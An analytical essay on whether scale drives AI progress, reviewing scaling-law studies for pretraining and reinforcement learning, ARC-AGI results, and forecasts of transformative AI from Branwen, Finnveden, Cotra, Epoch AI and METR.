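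A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects to separating compute from ideas, because researchers find most improvements by trial and error and couldn't have run the trials without cheap compute. This is probably right about the history, but it changes the hypothesis from "scale is enough" to "scale makes it possible to find whatever else is needed", which a believer in the weak hypothesis could readily accept.

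### Knowledge and mathematics

Pretraining compute matters more for some skills than for others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high the scores of post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. For six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that lies above the scores of 98% of the models from one period, then checked it against models from the next period.

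On four of the benchmarks, including the expert knowledge tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. On difficult competition mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising. Models with no training beyond pretraining were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions.

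This suggests that pretraining compute largely determines how much a model knows, while later training accounts for much of its mathematical ability. The stability is less striking than it sounds, because the main comparison covers openly available models over periods of mostly three months. Even if efficiency improves threefold a year, three months of progress is equivalent to only about 1.3 times as much compute, which a test like this could easily miss.

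### A straight line or a ceiling

The wide reading of the scaling hypothesis becomes much stronger if reinforcement learning follows its own scaling laws. Amodei told Patel that other companies had published results in which mathematics contest scores were log-linear in training time, so each tenfold increase in training time added the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

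A percentage can't rise along a straight line forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of processor time to study what happens, and found that a curve with a ceiling fitted more reliably than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe in one comparison, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid, so any further compute can add only about 6% of the possible gain.

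The researchers used the curve to forecast the success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters up to 100,000 hours, based on the first 50,000 hours of the run. The run closely followed the forecast. Reinforcement learning does resemble pretraining in being predictable in this way.

But the ceiling depends on the training recipe. The best one levelled off at about 61% on held-out mathematics problems, and several widely used alternatives levelled off lower. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have produced. Amodei could fairly reply that his list includes numerical stability. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

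Amodei's straight line may just be the middle of such a curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to two training runs and often could hardly tell them apart. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. A company that publishes a straight line may therefore not have trained long enough to see the bend.

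How progress is measured also matters. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two computer games and found that the average game score was hard to extrapolate. So they gave each agent a chess-style Elo rating, based on how often it outscored other agents on the same levels. The rating rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would therefore outscore the other on about four levels in five.

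Elo has no maximum, so it can show steady progress where a percentage would flatten. But Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. In the game Craftax, the best model size didn't always grow with compute, though the overall trend was predictable.

### New skills or old ones brought out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it had already learned from text, pretraining would deserve much of the credit for reasoning models. That would restore some support for the narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis.

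Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training seems to have concentrated the model's attempts on the methods it already used most. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

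They also compared the methods that one model used on 240 questions before and after training. Of the later answers, 12.7% used a method that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods weren't necessarily new, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

Chess allows a more controlled test, because researchers can vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that a model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model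 had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during this stage. A smaller experiment with a language model on mathematics showed the same pattern. Because pretraining and reinforcement learning compute make each other more effective, the result can't be neatly divided between them. The best split of compute also depended on the total budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

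The results on transfer are less encouraging for general capability. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Amodei expects broader training to solve this. He told Patel that companies began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He said the aim is to make models generalise, not to cover every skill. The transfer experiments used only mathematics and some code, so they are too narrow to refute him.

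### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 so that memorised skills would help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle.

More pretraining raised scores only slightly on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In his December 2024 report on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Chollet listed scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had used around 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT. An early version of o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer the questions. Yet Epoch AI lists o3 among the models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute.

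These scores don't establish that pretraining contributed five points and reasoning the rest. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on some of the public practice puzzles. An answer counts only if every square is right, so pretraining may also have brought a lot of partial progress that the score didn't measure. If language models are like the chess models, o3's reinforcement learning would have achieved much less with a weaker pretrained model.

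High scores also turned out not to require enormous amounts of compute at the time of use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified the result.

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on it. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments that a system has to explore. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test.

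These results refute the expectation that systems built around language models would keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to such failures in 2024 but can no longer do so. Marcus's claim that more data won't fix trouble with unusual cases also looks weaker than it did, but he was talking about scaling alone, which no ARC-AGI score from 2026 tests. The slow rise in scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o does come close to testing it, and supports his claim.

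The cause of the later gains is still unresolved. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, it scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The model thus gained 37 points from the program around it, the kind of contribution that Marcus says companies play down. But the standard harness also puts a program around the model, and leading models using it had scored almost nothing in March.

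Some of the rest may come from practice, since a company can generate any number of grid puzzles or small games and use them for reinforcement learning. If it did, a high score might reflect deliberate training in that skill, much as FineWeb-Edu teaches exam answers. If the model had practised only on mathematics, code and office work, the same score would be striking evidence that skills carry over to tasks nobody prepared it for. Comparing one model's scores before and after reinforcement learning, with and without such puzzles in the training, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

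## How forecasters used this evidence

In 2020 forecasters had few good measurements of what AI could do, so several tried to predict dates from the loss instead. The October study extended the language results to other kinds of data, but it plays only a small part in what they wrote. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of the period, had finished most of it before the study came out. Lukas Finnveden and two researchers at Epoch AI, who wrote later forecasts, cite the study in passing and take their numbers from work on language. They don't state how much weight the result for images, video and mathematics should get.

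### No line for human level

The study got a more direct reaction on the forum LessWrong after Branwen, under the username gwern, posted a link to it on 29 October 2020. One participant searched the paper for the word "human", found nothing, and asked where human performance would lie on the new graphs. A forecaster can use a falling curve to predict a date only if there is some level for it to reach. People had at least rough guesses about the human level for text, but it is hard even to define human performance at predicting the next colour value in a photograph.

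Another participant pointed out that the answer also affects how to interpret the fitted constant. If people's loss is higher than the constant, a large enough model will beat them. If it is lower, the constant can't be the entropy of the data and must reflect some limit of the networks.

Most of the discussion was about what would follow if a model reached human level at predicting text. The participant who had asked the question thought general human-level ability might arrive at about the same time. A second participant replied that such a model might understand language as well as people do but still lack the ability to discover new kinds of action, manage its own thinking over a long plan, and perhaps accumulate knowledge over time. It would then be an excellent text generator but not an agent. This second participant added that we find this hard to picture because language and planning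 have always come together in people.

The first participant suggested retraining the text predictor as an agent, or combining it with a search through possible actions. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered Go in roughly the second way, using a search through moves and a network that estimates the chance of winning. But Go has a small, fixed set of moves, while a real-world plan lasting decades involves millions of steps and actions that nobody has listed. The sceptical participant thought searching through those would be at least as hard a problem as language.

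This disagreement is much the same as the one between the strong and weak hypotheses. The new curves couldn't settle it because both sides were willing to assume that the curves would continue. Companies have since turned language models into agents by retraining them with reinforcement learning and building programs around them, which is close to what the first participant expected. The sceptic had said that "trivial extensions" of GPT wouldn't be enough, and it is still debatable whether reinforcement learning counts as trivial.

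### A date from human-level loss

The same participant had earlier asked a similar question about text alone, in *Where is human level on text prediction*. A presentation on GPT-3 by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people, which made it look as if one or two more steps would close the gap. However, GPT-3's figure came from Penn Tree Bank and the human figure from a different collection of text.

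The figure of 12 was extrapolated rather than measured directly. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) explains that the researchers who produced the figure had asked people to rate how human various sentences seemed. They fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some language models, the best of which was a small LSTM, and then extended the curve far beyond those models to the point corresponding to human sentences.

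For his forecast, Branwen assumed that human performance lay at about half of GPT-3's loss, or 0.86 nats per token instead of 1.73. The fitted formula for language implies that reaching this loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute of the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in about 2027, which he thought a little unlikely. If instead the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, such a model would cost $1 billion in 2038.

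The forecast depends heavily on the missing constant for language, which is the irreducible entropy of the text. If that entropy made up even half of GPT-3's loss, no amount of compute could halve the loss. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, the constant is 1.82 nats, more than GPT-3's entire loss, although the two figures are based on different text and tokens.

The estimate of human performance is just as doubtful. Another forum member converted GPT-3's loss to about 0.62 bits per character, assuming four characters per token. This was below a published range of 0.65 to 1.10 for people, so he concluded that GPT-3 was probably already well beyond them. Branwen thought GPT-3 was still substantially short of human performance. Yet by the same conversion, GPT-3's loss was already below the 0.7 bits per character that Branwen gave for people in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and his target of 0.86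 nats per token is only 0.31 bits per character.

The participant who had raised the question worried that predicting internet text as well as a person does might require human-level intelligence, in which case continued scaling would lead to it. If GPT-3 already predicted text better than people while lacking many of their abilities, that worry was mistaken, and he said this would lengthen his timelines a bit.

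### People against small models

Shlegeris and colleagues then tested people on the task itself. Sixty participants, most without special training, guessed each next token in random passages of web text and saw the right answer after every guess. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. A model with only 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant.

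Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%.

A language model's training loss depends on the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens, so guessing the most likely token is a slightly different task. Because people can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, a second experiment showed participants a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2. Participants rated how likely each was on an 11-option scale. From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated people's perplexity and found it higher than that of the small GPT-2 models.

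This second result is less reliable. Some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, which raises their estimated perplexity even if they understand the text. People were also at a disadvantage in both experiments because they had to predict tokens, many of which are fragments of words. When the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably. The models had also trained on billions of tokens, while the people had practised for a few hours at most. With enough practice, some people might beat the smaller models, though Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones.

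Matching human loss still doesn't show that a model has human-level ability. GPT-2 wrote far less coherently than people do, yet it predicted text at least as well as the participants. Writing a coherent sentence takes only one good continuation, while predicting text well requires sensible probabilities for all the plausible ones, which depend on details such as the author's punctuation habits and the frequency of rare surnames. A model can predict those details better than people do even if it loses track of the argument.

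The result does leave room for a weaker claim. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, sets out the premise that a model which understood every pattern in its text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It also considers that scaling might stop before then because the remaining patterns are too hard for the models. A believer in scale can accept the human comparison and say that the deepest patterns lie far beyond the point where people stop being able to predict. But then the forecaster can no longer use human performance as the threshold on the graph, and needs another way to tell how much improvement is enough.

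### From loss to test scores

Lukas Finnveden avoided the problem by using tests of ability to mark the levels. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published in December 2020, he takes the results of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions and asks how much more compute would bring their scores close to the maximum. The method has five steps:

1. Sort the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescale the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible performance.
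2. Plot each category against the logarithm of the model's loss. Model size would be misleading here, because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones.
3. Extend the trend, once with a straight line and once with an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top.
4. Use the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how many parameters N and tokens D would give the required loss. Training takes about 6ND operations.
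5. Convert the operations to dollars at 2020 prices.

Most categories improved at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the models made no progress at first and then improved very fast. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks are narrow and become easy once a model learns a single trick. Because scores in the other categories rose steadily, he became less inclined to expect big surprises from scale alone.

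He concluded that scores close to the maximum would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, costing about $1 billion. He thought 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much would more likely than not be enough. That would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better methods and cheaper hardware to cut this to perhaps $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

He thought a model with near-perfect scores on the tests could easily automate much of customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not most human work. None of the tests gave much direct evidence about making long-term plans or having new scientific ideas.

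The forecast assumes that two GPT-like models with the same loss have about the same skills, even if one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large. That assumption has held up reasonably well for models trained on the same text. It allows skills to improve at different rates, since each category has its own curve.

Finnveden uses the October study by Henighan and colleagues for two fairly technical points. Its discussion of why the trends for compute and data eventually contradict each other helped him choose which law to extend beyond about a trillion parameters. He also cites its curves to support his expectation that test scores will keep improving with compute even after the total loss starts to flatten. Separately, he considers images and video as a possible source of data. If text ran out, he suggests, companies might train models to predict the pixels of videos, though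 he expects a byte of video to teach a model less than a byte of text. He doesn't argue that the results for other modalities make human-level AI more likely, or sooner.

### Biological anchors

Finnveden compared his estimates with a much more extensive forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She was trying to predict transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then how soon somebody could afford it.

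The compute estimates start from biological anchors, such as the amount of computation in a human brain or in all the brains in evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low. For the brain-based anchors, scaling laws then give the amount of data a network of that size would need.

The amount of compute also depends on what she called the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. For predicting text, one token is enough, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For learning a new skill, telling whether a change helped might take days of experience, and training might then need 100,000 times as much compute.

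The forum was divided over whether long-term planning needs a separate breakthrough. Cotra's model assumes that it doesn't, and that a network of about the same size can learn it with more training. This assumption is close to the strong scaling hypothesis. Falling loss on text, images or video can't confirm it, because those curves all measure predictions with the shortest possible horizon. Finnveden said he wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent idea.

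The October study can't have shaped the original forecast. Cotra (2020) dates the part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* on training compute to July 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the report, she says she wrote most of it before then. She also says the report grew out of discussions with Amodei and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, though she stresses that the conclusions are her own. She could have learned ideas about scaling from those discussions without reading any paper.

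Her forecast centred on the early 2050s, but by August 2022 she had moved it to around 2040. Too much else had happened in AI by then to credit the October study with the change based on timing alone.

One result from outside language did affect the report's forecast, and helped make it too late. Cotra had to estimate how quickly better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given ability. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could aim directly at a simple image benchmark, and settled on around 30% a year. The actual rate for language models turned out to be nearer 200%.

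The Astral Codex Ten post compares two growth rates for effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's later version of it put growth at 3.6 times a year, but according to figures from Epoch AI, effective compute actually grew 10.7 times a year. The error compounds, so over five years the first rate gives an increase of about 600 times and the second about 140,000 times. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

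Astral Codex Ten regards all this as a success for Cotra's premises, since progress has been smooth and has come from giant data centres. That is only partly right, because better methods contributed almost as much as more compute: of the factor of 10.7, compute accounts for 3.6 and methods for 3.0. Effective compute is a convenient unit for forecasters because it combines the two, but that also means a correct forecast in that unit doesn't show whether scale alone would have been enough.

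### Text that no judge can tell apart

Epoch AI's 2023 forecast, known as the Direct Approach, works from a model's loss rather than from comparisons with the brain or benchmark scores. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as those scientists at writing scientific papers.

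A model's reducible loss measures how easy it is to tell its text from human text. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. If the judge knows the exact probabilities under both, each token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the reducible loss. Reaching 90% confidence means odds of nine to one, which requires ln 9, or about 2.2, nats of evidence. With a reducible loss of 0.2 nats per token, that takes about 11 tokens.

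Real judges are much slower because they miss most of the clues. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by multiplying the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. The table uses a factor of 50 and calculates compute from the scaling exponent of 0.155 in the originally published Chinchilla fit, which they relied on.

| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a judge 50 times slower needs | Compute, relative to the first row |
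|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 550 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 110 | 5,500 | about 3 million |
| 0.002 | 1,100 | 55,000 | about 8 trillion |

To get a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a text must fool the judge before the model could transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu collected guesses from Epoch AI's staff and settled on a length of roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens and a slowdown of about 10 to 290. Because the exponent is so small, going from one end of either range to the other changes the required compute by nine to eleven orders of magnitude. The corrected exponent of 0.178 reduces each step in the table from a factor of about 3 million to about 400,000. Barnett and Besiroglu call their results highly preliminary and propose narrowing the slowdown range with experiments in which people try to spot model-written text.

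They also describe the result as an upper bound. A program can play Go very well without playing like a person, so a model might transform the economy long before people could mistake its work for a human's.

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) names a second key assumption in the paper, that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. The October study bears on this assumption. Barnett and Besiroglu cite it in one sentence, alongside similar findings in reinforcement learning, as evidence that power laws fit many modalities. The citation supports their claim that the method could work for any kind of sequence, but it doesn't enter their calculation for transformative AI, which uses only the language fit.

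The experiments on human prediction don't refute the Direct Approach, because it compares the model with the text people write, not with how well people predict text. Even GPT-3 was far from matching human-written text.

A more serious problem is that the fitted constant may not be the entropy of the text, just as it wasn't the entropy of the answers for the mathematics models of 2020. The Direct Approach would imply that a mathematics model at the fitted floor of 0.14 nats per token was perfect, and that no judge could ever tell its answers from correct ones. If the 0.14 nats were really error, an ideal judge would need only about 16 tokens of answers to tell them apart. A similar mistake about text would make the supposed upper bound an underestimate, and it would matter more to forecasters aiming for a smaller excess loss.

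### Measuring tasks in hours

By 2026, forecasters had a measure of ability that they could extrapolate without first predicting the loss. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

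Cotra's horizon length is an assumption about how much experience training requires, while METR's similarly named measure is a test result. The Astral Codex Ten post treats the two as much the same thing. A model could train on short tasks and then succeed at long ones, which would be good evidence against Cotra's assumption that long tasks need much more training compute.

Forecasters still have to choose which time horizon matters. The Astral Codex Ten post reports that the AI Futures team, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, guesses that AI would seriously begin to improve itself at a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months. The post warns that this might correspond to a quite different number on METR's graph. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet measure horizons that long.

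Time horizons partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody had a scaling law for abilities. They measure work that people would pay for, and they have risen steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend. But METR plots them against each model's release date, not against compute. The trend steepens around 2024, when companies began to let models reason at length before answering, and a graph of release dates can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of growing scale.
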